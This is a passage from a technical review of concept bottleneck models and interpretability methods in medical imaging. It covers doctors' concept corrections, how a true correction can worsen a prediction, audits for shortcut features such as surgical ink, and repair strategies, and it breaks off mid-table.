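In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let doctors make the corrections. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, some of them trainees, each diagnosed ten skin images showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM supplied a diagnosis and scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each concept had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving it immediately updated the model's diagnosis. Some of the doctors also saw saliency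 maps. The model was right on seven of the ten images.

Seven doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Furby and colleagues classed 48 of the changes as attempts to fix an error, because the doctor changed the concept once and left it close to 0 or 1. The other 45 looked more like experiments to see how the model would react. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

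The seven doctors who made corrections were right in 78.6% of their 70 diagnoses, and the five who made none were right in 78.0% of their 50. This difference is smaller than the change a single diagnosis would make to either group's rate. The doctors also chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in skill or interest to begin with.

Both groups did better than the model's 70%, but this doesn't show that the model helped them. As Bogani and colleagues point out, nobody in the study worked unaided, saw only the label, or saw concepts without being able to change them. Dermatologists might well reach 78% on these images by themselves. The model was also wrong on only three images, which is too few to learn much about how doctors handle its mistakes.

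Furby and colleagues do conclude that corrections help doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy warrants. The model was right in 70% of cases. Doctors agreed with its first diagnosis in 81.8% of cases when they left the sliders alone and in 65.6% when they used them.

A simpler explanation is that doctors who disagree with a diagnosis have more reason to use the sliders than doctors who agree with it. Agreement would then be lower in the corrected cases even if the sliders didn't change anyone's opinion. An agreement rate near 70% also isn't evidence of good judgement in itself, since doctors could agree with the model that often while accepting wrong diagnoses and rejecting correct ones.

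After the doctors' changes, the concept values were generally more accurate or about as accurate as before, so the doctors did know their concepts. But the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues suspect that the doctors were correcting concepts that carried little weight in the model's calculation, which would also explain why so few changes altered the diagnosis. A doctor can't tell how much the diagnosis depends on a concept such as "plaque" until she moves its slider, which may be why about half of the changes looked like experiments.

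The group with saliency maps made only 11 of the 93 changes but had higher accuracy (81.7% vs. 75.0%). With so few doctors, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it doesn't support the idea that more correcting leads to better diagnoses.

### Lay people playing Blackjack

In a larger study from the same paper, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a CBM. The concepts were facts about the cards on the table, such as the total of the player's hand. One version of the model gave the best move 98.9% of the time. The researchers made a worse version, which gave the best move 81.3% of the time, by training it on aces and sevens with a different design from those in the game. Participants saw the model's advice alone, with concepts, or with concepts they could change. Some in the last group also saw saliency maps.

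Seeing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one (p = 0.042 for both together, in a one-sided test). Correcting the concepts was less clearly useful. Of the 52 people who could make corrections, 23 did, and they did not play significantly better than the others. Among people without saliency maps, those who made corrections did better than those who didn't when the model was poor (84.3% against 75.7%), and slightly worse when it was good (83.8% against 86.6%). This pattern is plausible, but each of these figures comes from a handful of players who chose for themselves whether to make corrections.

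Bogani and colleagues also object to the sliders. The dealer's card either is a ten or it isn't, so it's hard to know what a player means by setting the slider for that concept to 0.6.

### Lay people judging emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 363 lay people in one task and 342 in another. The first task was to decide whether an email was legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The second was to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". In both tasks the model had six concepts, which people could only switch on or off. Everyone judged ten items, which the researchers selected so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two.

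| What people saw | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people with concepts did significantly better than people with no AI, but not significantly better than people with only the label.

On emails that the model had classified wrongly, people who could read the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). In the 2024 melanoma study, the same comparison slightly favoured showing only the label. The gain on the emails is easy to miss in the overall figures because the model misclassified only two emails in ten, so 13 points on those emails adds less than three points to overall accuracy.

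When the model had called a legitimate email fraudulent, seeing only this wrong label roughly halved a person's odds of answering correctly, compared with having no AI (odds ratio 0.53). This result is only just significant (p = 0.049), before any adjustment for the number of comparisons. For people who also saw the concepts, the odds were nearly the same as without AI (0.91). So the concepts seem to have protected people from a wrong label, without making them better at judging these emails than they would have been by themselves.

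The 68% result is good but not yet strong evidence. The p-value is close to the usual threshold, and each person saw only two emails that the model had misclassified, drawn from a pool of six. The benefit did not recur with the sparrows, where the only significant differences between groups were on birds that the model had identified correctly. The researchers had also removed senders' addresses from the emails to limit useful clues outside the concepts. A list of concepts might add less in a real inbox, where a strange address can reveal a fraud.

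Letting people change the concepts brought no further gain with the emails. People changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, but most concepts on a screen are right. If 10 of the 60 concept values a person sees are wrong, at these rates they would correct about two and make four or five of the right ones wrong. Accuracy was about the same on emails where people changed concepts (82%) as on those where they didn't (83%).

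Some of the "spoiled" values may have been reasonable disagreements, since whether a message has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. Language models generated the original concept labels for the emails, and when two of the researchers labelled the study's emails themselves, they initially agreed on only 74% of the values. The two researchers agreed on 90% for the sparrows, where participants' corrections were also more selective, changing 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones.

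With the sparrows, Bogani and colleagues do report a benefit from editing, but only after excluding the 30 of 86 people in the editing group who never changed a concept. Accuracy among the remaining 56 was 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

This exclusion undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable. The label-only group must also have included people who would not have changed any concepts, but nobody can identify and remove them. The 86% is therefore the score of only the more active members of one group, while the other group's score includes everyone. People were also more accurate on birds where they made a change (88%) than on birds where they didn't (79%), but this proves little for the same reason.

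Bogani and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that motivation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement with the emails. But the email results did shift in the same direction. Compared with people who had no AI, the editing group's odds of a correct answer were 1.65 times as high before the exclusion and 2.04 times as high after it. Active participants may simply be better at both tasks. It is safer to compare the groups with everyone included. On that comparison, the editing group scored 83% and the label-only group 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

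The sparrow study excluded 209 of its 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group without AI. To even out the groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. They report that using only the first 400 people gives the same results.

An exploratory finding suggests that editing may also keep people from rejecting a right answer because of a wrong concept. When the model identified a sparrow correctly but showed wrong concepts, people who could only read the concepts tended to reject its answer more often as the number of wrong ones grew, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), though the trend among the readers was not significant by itself. Editing may help because people can fix a wrong concept and see that the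 answer stays the same. If the effect holds up, it would matter for medical models, which Nahiduzzaman and colleagues found often reach correct diagnoses with at least one wrong concept.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to specialists. Lay people knew little about sparrows that they could check the model's answer against, so a named feature gave them something to look for. A dermatologist already knows the features and usually has a diagnosis in mind, so she should be better at spotting a wrong concept but may need the help less.

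### Radiologists revising one another's descriptors

In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists revised the concepts that went into a model. The paper's model takes an ultrasound image and standard descriptors of the lesion, such as its shape, margin and orientation. It is not a CBM, because a radiologist has to supply the descriptors.

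The eight radiologists, four junior and four senior, reviewed the existing descriptors and changed those they thought were wrong. The researchers then ran the model again with each radiologist's version. Its performance improved with some versions and worsened with others, but most differences were not significant. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust to disagreement between radiologists.

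That reading is reasonable, and reassuring if different doctors will enter the descriptors. But we learn less from it about correcting a model's mistakes, because the original descriptors came from other radiologists and the eight were mostly replacing one expert's opinion with another's. Most of the eight also disagreed on only some of the descriptors.

The model did depend on its descriptors. When the researchers removed all margin descriptors and retrained it, its AUC fell from about 0.82 to 0.78. In one malignant case, deleting the word "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.744. A single change can therefore alter a prediction substantially, even though the revisions made little difference on average. A fairer test of correction would have radiologists revise descriptors that a model had predicted, including incorrect ones, and measure whether their changes made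 the diagnosis more accurate.

Zhong and colleagues also report that the radiologists' own AUC rose from 0.755 to 0.788 with the model's help. They compared reading alone to reading with the model's whole output, so the result can't show what the descriptors or their revision contributed.

### How a true correction can make the answer worse

A true correction can also do damage in a model without leakage, as simple arithmetic shows.

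Suppose a model uses two concepts, both of which count towards melanoma: an atypical network, meaning an irregular grid of pigmented lines, and a blue-white veil. Its final step computes

logit = −1 + 2 × network + 3 × veil

and turns the logit into a probability of melanoma:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−logit)

The mole is a melanoma with an atypical network and no veil, so the true values are 1 and 0. The model predicts 0 and 1, getting both wrong. The table also gives the loss, a standard measure of error equal to −ln(probability given to the true diagnosis). The loss is in nats, and a lower loss is better.

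| Values used | Logit | Probability of melanoma | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own (network 0, veil 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Only the veil corrected (0, 0) | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Only the network corrected (1, 1) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Both corrected (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The model starts with the right diagnosis because its two errors cancel out. The dermatologist notices that there is no veil and sets that value to 0. Her correction is accurate, but it lowers the probability of melanoma from 0.88 to 0.27 and changes the model's answer to benign. The probability recovers to 0.73 only if she also notices the missing network.

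Even after both corrections, the probability of melanoma is 0.73, below the original 0.88. This drop is expected, because the model gives 0.73 to any mole with an atypical network and no veil, and the original 0.88 was partly luck. The danger comes earlier, when she has corrected the veil but not the network. If she had corrected the network first, the model would have predicted melanoma throughout.

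When a true correction changes the diagnosis, she can't tell whether it removed the model's only mistake or exposed a second one. It would be sensible for her to check the remaining concepts, especially those with large weights, before accepting the new diagnosis. An interface could prompt her to do so.

The oracle experiments average over many cases, so they can show a clear overall benefit even when some patients' predictions get worse. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues measured this directly. They define the harm of a correction as the average loss after it minus the average loss before it, so a positive value means worse predictions. They focused mainly on partial corrections, because nobody will check every concept in a long list.

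In one study, researchers drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts each for bird photographs. For each list, they trained a hybrid concept bottleneck model (CBM), which makes its final prediction from both the concepts and some unnamed activations. They then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values one at a time, in 512 random orders. Without special training, the model's predictions were worse on average after all 50 corrections than before the first.

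One known remedy is to train the model to predict well when it receives all the true concept values. With this training, the average harm after all 50 corrections fell from 0.0198 nats to −0.0019, which means the full set of corrections slightly improved the predictions. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the average prediction was still worse at some point than with no corrections.

Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second penalty. During training, they repeatedly corrected a random part of the list, then one more concept, and penalised the model if the extra correction raised the loss. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%.

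The 91.2% sounds worse than it is because it counts every order with a rise, however small. The rise at the worst point on any order averaged only 0.0054 nats across the concept lists, which lowers the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value. But these rises are averages over a whole set of photographs, which can hide a few cases as bad as the melanoma above.

Harm was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what determines the species. Verghese and colleagues suggest a different mechanism from the cancelling errors in the melanoma example. The final step learns which unnamed activations usually go with which concept scores. A correction changes the score but not those activations, so the final step receives a combination that was rare or absent in training. The same can happen with a complete list when two concepts normally occur together and the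 user changes only one. Concept lists in real medical tasks are seldom complete, so developers should expect some corrections to cause this problem.

### Why less harm can also mean less help

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, November 2026) warns about training models to minimise measured harm. A model could avoid all harm by ignoring every correction, but it would then be useless.

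Their remedy is an audit that counts harm and benefit separately. For each correction, they record how much the loss went up or down. Harm, H, is the average of the rises, counting every fall as zero. Useful gain, G, is the average of the falls, counting every rise as zero. This gives

loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

Suppose that an expert makes one correction on each of two moles, first with a model that responds strongly and then with one that responds half as much:

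| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss, first mole | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Change in loss, second mole | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Harm, H | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Useful gain, G | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average change in loss | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The weak model does half as much harm, but corrections also improve its predictions by only half as much. A developer who looked only at the harm results would choose the weak model.

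Corrections can also appear to do less harm if the model's uncorrected predictions get worse while its corrected predictions stay the same, although no patient is better off.

Lai and colleagues found both effects when they repeated the bird experiment with Verghese and colleagues' second penalty. The penalty lowered the share of orders with a harmful point by 39.5 percentage points, nearly matching the 39.9 in the original, and hardly affected accuracy. But with the penalty, the loss, which the original paper had not reported, was higher for all 80 concept lists. It was higher before, during and after the corrections. Once the researchers had adjusted the models' confidence, the difference was about 0.005 nats, most of it present before any correction.

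The researchers then held the uncorrected predictions fixed, so that the penalty could only change how the model responded to corrections. After a single correction, the penalised model had 8.5% of the ordinary model's harm and 9.3% of its useful gain, so the penalty had mostly made the model respond less to everything. In the models trained in the usual way, the researchers could get the same reduction in the worst partial harm without the penalty by shrinking the ordinary model's response to about an eighth of its size. This also gave a lower loss than the penalty did.

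For birds, all of these quantities are small, including the harm done by the penalty. The medical results matter more. Lai and colleagues used three collections of breast ultrasound images, in which specialists had labelled six groups of concepts, such as margin and shape. They compared two ways of training a model to accept corrections, one minimising the average loss over possible corrections and the other minimising the worst loss. Both models started from the same uncorrected predictions.

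Training for the worst case lowered harm in all 21 comparisons, but it lowered useful gain by more, so the corrected predictions were worse in every comparison. When the training and test images came from the same collection, harm fell by 0.008, 0.020 and 0.039 nats in the three collections, and gain fell by 0.017, 0.039 and 0.073 nats. In one typical benign case, correcting the shape or the margin helped the model trained for the worst case only about half as much as it helped the other model, while a harmful correction to the calcifications hurt both models about equally.

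The researchers also imagined a developer who chooses between the two training methods based only on harm. With two corrections per patient, the method this developer chose would fix 0.7 to 3.4 fewer wrong diagnoses per hundred patients than the other.

The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies would be. The models were also poor at detecting concepts. On one collection, they did worse in every group of concepts than a program that always guessed the most common value. Lai and colleagues say that better detectors might change the result. A separate test on 146 patients found a result in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Comparing models from a shared starting point also doesn't show which finished model a hospital should prefer, since starting from the other model's predictions reversed at least one comparison.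 Lai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the loss before and after correction for each model as it would actually run, alongside harm and gain.

Like the earlier simulations, the audit uses only accurate corrections. A dermatologist will make some mistaken ones, and a model that responds strongly to corrections will respond strongly to those too. A somewhat weaker response might therefore suit real users better than it suits an oracle. A hospital could test this by applying the same accounting to its own doctors' changes, right and wrong, once biopsies have settled the diagnoses.

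## Finding a flaw that affects many cases

Correcting cases one at a time may not reveal a flaw that many of them share. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified melanoma network that gave higher melanoma scores when the skin had surgical markings. With the markings, the share of harmless moles it correctly identified fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

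A developer looking for such a flaw might start by collecting the model's wrong answers and checking what they have in common. Suppose she notices that many of the false alarms have ink near the mole. To test whether ink is causing them, she builds a TCAV vector for "ink" and checks whether ink raises the melanoma score. Then she adds ink to clean pictures, or photographs the same moles before and after marking, and sees whether the model's answers change. Storås and colleagues did something similar when they pasted instruments into endoscopy pictures.

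Concept-based explanations can help an expert form or test a hypothesis about a flaw. They can't replace changing the input and checking how the model's output changes, because TCAV sometimes gives a high score to a concept that the network doesn't use.

Testing a hypothesis is much easier than forming one. An expert can search by name for a known shortcut, meaning one that somebody already suspects. She can't do this for an unknown shortcut, which nobody has thought of, and if it always occurs with the disease in her data, it will cause no errors for her to collect.

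### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues, who described the engineer with the flawed knee model, planted shortcuts in training images to test whether explanations reveal them. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays with arthritis grades, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, they altered every picture from the "pre-puberty" class by adding a hospital tag, adding two vertical stripes or blurring the background, and then trained a network on the result.

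To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = (pictures that switch to the linked class when the signal is added) ÷ (pictures without the signal that the model had put in another class)

If a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 180 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class.

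They could then compare explanations of flawed and sound models. For saliency maps they used a similarity index on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives the range across four saliency methods on the hand X-rays:

| Situation | Maps compared | A useful method scores | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The flawed model's map of a picture with the signal, and a map marking only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
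| Unknown signal | The flawed and the sound model's maps of a picture without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The flawed and the sound model's maps of a picture with the signal | Low | 0.47–0.68 for both signals taken together | 0.47–0.51 |

An engineer who looks at tagged pictures will therefore see the maps highlight the tag, but she would probably miss the blur. The maps may also highlight the tag when the model is sound. On tagged hand X-rays, the similarity between the sound model's maps and a map marking only the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, although the tag hardly ever changed that model's answer. Guided backpropagation, whose maps resembled an edge detector's in the earlier test with random weights, was best at marking the tag but also most prone to false alarms.

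The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. With the tag, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. So the flawed model's maps differed from the sound model's even on pictures without a tag. But an engineer who receives only one model has no sound model to compare it with, and a map of an untagged picture can't show her a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to the flaw.

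The TCAV tests used concepts based on the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When the planted signals were also tested by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms about sound models. The scores for the clinical concepts alone did not distinguish flawed models from sound ones for any of the three signals, so an engineer who ran TCAV only on a sensible list of anatomical concepts would have seen nothing unusual.

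A third type of explanation lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. It has the same weakness, because the engineer must happen to start from a picture with a tag and then notice that the influential pictures have tags too.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants, who judged models that classify dog breeds. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone (the control group) or the predictions with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. A random half of the design told participants about possible shortcuts, and the other half did not. These are the median ratings:

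| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, those with TCAV rated the flawed model 2 and the control group rated it 4. Among unwarned participants, every explanation group rated it 3 and the control group again rated it 4. The differences in the unwarned groups were statistically significant, but Adebayo and colleagues do not count a 3, the middle of the scale, as a conclusive rejection. They conclude that only the warned TCAV users rejected the flawed model.

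The explanations may still have made some people uneasy about the flawed model. Unwarned participants with saliency maps or TCAV rated it one point below the sound model, while the control group rated both the same. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, since warned participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model one point *above* the sound one. A low rating also doesn't show that the person had worked out what was wrong, and a developer who feels uneasy about a model still has to find the tag before she can fix the problem.

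About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, including 30 researchers and 21 practitioners, but 52 people had no familiarity with machine learning. The task used dog breeds, which require no medical knowledge. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of developers than of clinicians, although including people without machine-learning experience dilutes it.

### Dermatologists who name what changed

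Experts have found dependencies in models without being told to look for them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five melanoma classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. They gave dermatologists counterfactual images, which are versions of a picture altered so that the classifier gives a different answer.

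A second neural network, the generator, makes these images. DeGrave and colleagues trained it alongside each classifier to produce altered images that look real, receive the intended melanoma score, and can be turned back into roughly the original by the same generator. They used it to make two versions of each lesion, one that the classifier called benign and one it called malignant. If the malignant version has darker pigment and more brown spots on the surrounding skin, the classifier probably responds to at least one of those changes.

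Two board-certified dermatologists then compared the two versions without knowing which was which or which classifier had produced the pair. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list to speed up the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add terms. A fixed list of clinical concepts would have left out much of what they found.

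All five classifiers depended heavily on how dark the lesion was. Darker pigment made them more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist, except for one classifier on a type of image it had not been trained on. Some also responded to a blue-white veil. But the dermatologists also recorded differences in the skin around the lesion, such as hair, skin grooves and a pinkish tint. In ordinary clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it was consistently associated with a prediction of "malignant". It wasn't possible to tell from the images whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, but either would be a problem for patients with dark skin.

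DeGrave and colleagues confirmed one of these findings by shifting the colours of 20,260 skin images and recording each classifier's response. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' observations had suggested. The researchers could not check most of the other features this way, because they had no reliable method of adding, say, an atypical pigment network without altering anything else.

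The dermatologists rejected pictures with visible artefacts, put the differences into words, and judged which ones had medical meaning, none of which the software could do. They did not have to guess where to look, since the generator had exaggerated whatever changed the classifier's output. Finding the cause in the training data is a further step. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier might link hair to melanoma because many melanomas in its training pictures happened to be on hairy skin. A developer would have to check those pictures to find out.

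This takes a lot of work. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. The dermatologists took about half an hour to review every twenty pairs. The final set had 192 lesions for each of five classifiers, so reviewing it all would take one person about 24 hours.

DeGrave and colleagues had no control group, so we don't know whether dermatologists with saliency maps, or with just a folder of the classifier's mistakes, would have found the same things. The researchers also did not plant a flaw, so the study can't show how many flaws the dermatologists missed or how often they named a feature that didn't matter. The colour test makes the study more convincing than a set of plausible explanations would be, but it confirms only one item on the list.

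The differences may come from the generator rather than the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary or how the generator learned to depict disease. DeGrave and colleagues changed how they trained their generator to discourage irrelevant alterations, but the only way to know how well such an audit works is to test it on a classifier with a known flaw.

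### An audit with known answers

Rahman and colleagues came close to this in November 2026. Their generator has seven settings, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. They raise one setting from 0 to 1, keep the other six fixed, and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

To test this audit, they trained control classifiers to detect a single feature each, such as an atypical pigment network. If the audit works, changing that feature's setting should change the control's output more than changing any other. The audit identified the right feature for all 16 controls, while their version of TCAV identified it for 11. One reason for TCAV's failures is that they applied it to layers near the end of the network. In two of the three network types in the study, everything after that layer is linear, so the gradient is the same for every picture. Every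 picture then counts the same way toward the TCAV score, which can only be 0 or 1. TCAV might do better at other layers.

Controls with a known answer were difficult to make. In an earlier attempt, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to separate pictures with high and low scores for blue-white veil. The audit failed to identify veil as the target. But almost no picture in the collection had a clear veil, and the two groups differed much more in their blood vessels than in their veils, so the classifier had probably learned to separate the pictures by their vessels. For the 16 later controls, the researchers paired pictures that differed in the target feature and were similar in the other six.

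The successful audit still has weaknesses that would matter to a developer. Raising the pigmentation setting increased measured veil even more than measured pigmentation, so a strong response to that setting doesn't prove that pigmentation is the cause. Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, which could teach them nothing about melanoma, and eleven of these also responded most strongly to pigmentation. The finding still holds because real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly, but a developer who audited only her own model would not have this comparison.

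The audit by Rahman and colleagues also covers only the seven features on its checklist, all of them clinical, so it would not reveal a dependence on rulers or ink. No dermatologist looked at the images. DeGrave and colleagues used experts and did not limit them to a fixed list of features, but unlike Rahman and colleagues, they had no known answers to check the findings against. A better test would plant a flaw in a classifier and compare dermatologists who see counterfactual images from it with dermatologists who see only its predictions.

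### Checking thousands of pictures for named concepts

If explanations work best for shortcuts that somebody has already named, one remedy is to name and test many more possible shortcuts. This has been difficult because experts would have to label each concept in each image. University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes a model that automates the labelling. Its developers trained MONET on more than 100,000 pairs of skin images and text from medical articles and textbooks. A user types in a concept, and MONET scores how well each image matches it.

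MONET's scores are useful but far from perfect. Their average AUC was 0.766 on 21 concepts that dermatologists had labelled, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.692 for a network trained directly on such labels.

MONET lets a developer look for suspicious patterns in images before she has a model. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, by MONET's developers, describes an audit of more than 70,000 skin images from a public collection that many researchers use for training. The audit found that the links between concepts and malignancy differed between sources of images, which could explain why a model trained at one hospital does worse at another. In the same collection, MONET also picked out purple ink and orange stickers, which have no medical meaning. Doctors often use the ink to mark lesions for biopsy, and the stickers appear mostly in pictures of children,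 whose lesions are largely benign.

A model trained on these pictures might use the stickers as a shortcut. MONET shows that this shortcut is available, but the developer still has to add or remove stickers to see whether her model uses it. She also has to think of typing "orange sticker". Dermatologists checked that the pictures MONET retrieved showed the right concepts, but MONET's developers did not compare people searching for flaws with the tool to people searching without it.

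### Methods that propose the concept

Other tools suggest concepts so that the developer doesn't have to guess them. Adebayo and colleagues tested one called ACE, which cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a possible concept for TCAV. It can suggest a hospital tag only if the segmentation isolates the tag, which happened in 25% of their examples. ACE was ineffective for stripes and blur.

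Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, start from the errors of a CBM. CB-SLICE looks for error slices, which are groups of cases where the model fails in the same way. It begins by finding the concepts that most affect the answer in the cases the model got wrong. Each concept gets a score for each case:

T = (1 − c) × D₀ + c × D₁

Here c is the model's predicted probability that the concept is present. D₀ and D₁ measure how far the answer would move if the concept were set to 0 or 1, respectively. Both use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

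The melanoma model from the previous section has a logit of −1 + 2 × network + 3 × veil. For a mole rated 0.2 for network and 0.9 for veil, it gives a melanoma probability of 0.89. Setting the veil to 0 would lower this to 0.35, and setting it to 1 would raise it to 0.92. The veil's score is 0.1 × 0.821 + 0.9 × 0.004, or about 0.086, while the same calculation for the network gives about 0.018. If the mole is actually benign, the veil is the more likely source of the error.

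CB-SLICE averages these scores over the cases the model got wrong in each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. It then groups the wrong cases that have similar values for those concepts, favouring groups whose members share the same true values. It describes each group by the concepts that most determine whether a case belongs to it. For example, a developer might read that one group consists of benign moles in which the model falsely detected a veil.

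Konforti and colleagues tested this on four sets of pictures with known problem groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the closest match among the groups that a method had found, and counted how many of its ten most typical members really belonged. For CBMs whose two parts were trained together, the average shares were:

| Pictures | CB-SLICE | Best of the other methods |
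|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 83% | 62% |
| Faces | 84% | 64% |
| Cats and dogs | 91% | 86% |
| Pairs of digits | 100% | 50% |

These results are good, but in all four sets the shortcut was already on the model's list of concepts. The bird model had concepts for the background, and the digit model had one for the colour red, which was the planted shortcut. CB-SLICE could not identify a hospital tag as the shortcut if the list held only clinical concepts. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a complete and accurate set of concepts.

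A concept-based explanation can still correct a developer's assumptions. A developer would expect the bird model to fail because it confuses the background with the species, but it classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly. In one group that it got wrong, it had misjudged the birds' size, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The size error and the lake in the background together pushed the model towards answering "water bird".

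CB-SLICE also finds groups in which the model gets every listed concept right but the answer wrong. As in the retinopathy example at the start, the doctor would have no concept to correct. In the digit pictures, the model recognised both digits in pairs of 1s that were not red, but it had seen few such pairs in training and got the sum wrong. That suggests collecting more examples of them. Konforti and colleagues judged the newly found groups themselves by looking at examples, and no outside developers or domain experts used the tool.

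The doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) avoids the fixed list in a different way. Its method, TextCAVs, builds a concept vector from a word instead of from example pictures. It uses a vision-language model, which represents words and pictures in the same space, and learns a linear map from that space to the activations of the network being studied. Testing another concept then takes only another word, so a developer can test a long list and see which concepts most influence each class, including ones she would never have collected pictures for.

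Nicolson shows how engineers could use this to debug a network that reads chest X-rays, and also tests it on networks that process ordinary photographs and have planted flaws known as trojans. A trojan makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the picture, and the highest-scoring words should point to that trigger. Crowd-workers took part in the trojan test. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) also had people identify planted flaws, using images synthesised to show what a network responds to.

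Planted triggers are useful because everyone knows the right answer, but they are easier to judge than the features a model might rely on in a hospital, since even a lay person can tell that a trigger should not influence the model's output. Support devices, such as tubes and wires, are harder to judge, and Nicolson reports that their frequency varies between the classes of chest X-ray. Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain detects the treatment and may miss patients who have not had it yet. A developer could mistake "drain" at the top of the list for "collapsed lung" for a sign that the model works.

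## Repairing the model from expert feedback

Suppose an audit has confirmed that ink near a mole raises a model's melanoma score. A dermatologist can correct the cases she sees, but each correction lasts for one case, and the hospital wants the model to stop responding to ink altogether. A developer can attempt this in four ways:

| Repair | What the expert supplies | What changes | What can go wrong |
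|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or reweight a concept | The name of the unwanted concept | Weights in the final step | Another concept carries the same information, or the remaining ones are too weak |
| Suppress a direction inside the network | Example pictures with and without ink | The activations at one layer | Similar concepts lose information too |
| Retrain with a penalty | A rule such as "ignore ink", or an outline of the right region | The weights, through further training | The model learns a substitute that nobody penalised |
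| Change the data | Pictures that break the link between ink and disease, or a way to identify them | The training set, and then the weights | There are too few such pictures, or they bring a shortcut of their own |

### Deleting a concept from the final step

Suppose the model computes its melanoma score from three concepts,

score = −1.5 + 3 × ink + 2 × veil + 1 × streaks

and calls a mole malignant if the score is above zero. Ink has the largest weight because doctors at the training hospital marked the moles that worried them. The ink is bluish, so it also confuses the veil detector, which gives a harmless inked mole a veil score of 0.6. A veil is a legitimate sign of melanoma, but its score now carries some of the same information as the ink score.

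| Mole | Ink | Veil | Streaks | Original score | Ink deleted | Ink deleted, other weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
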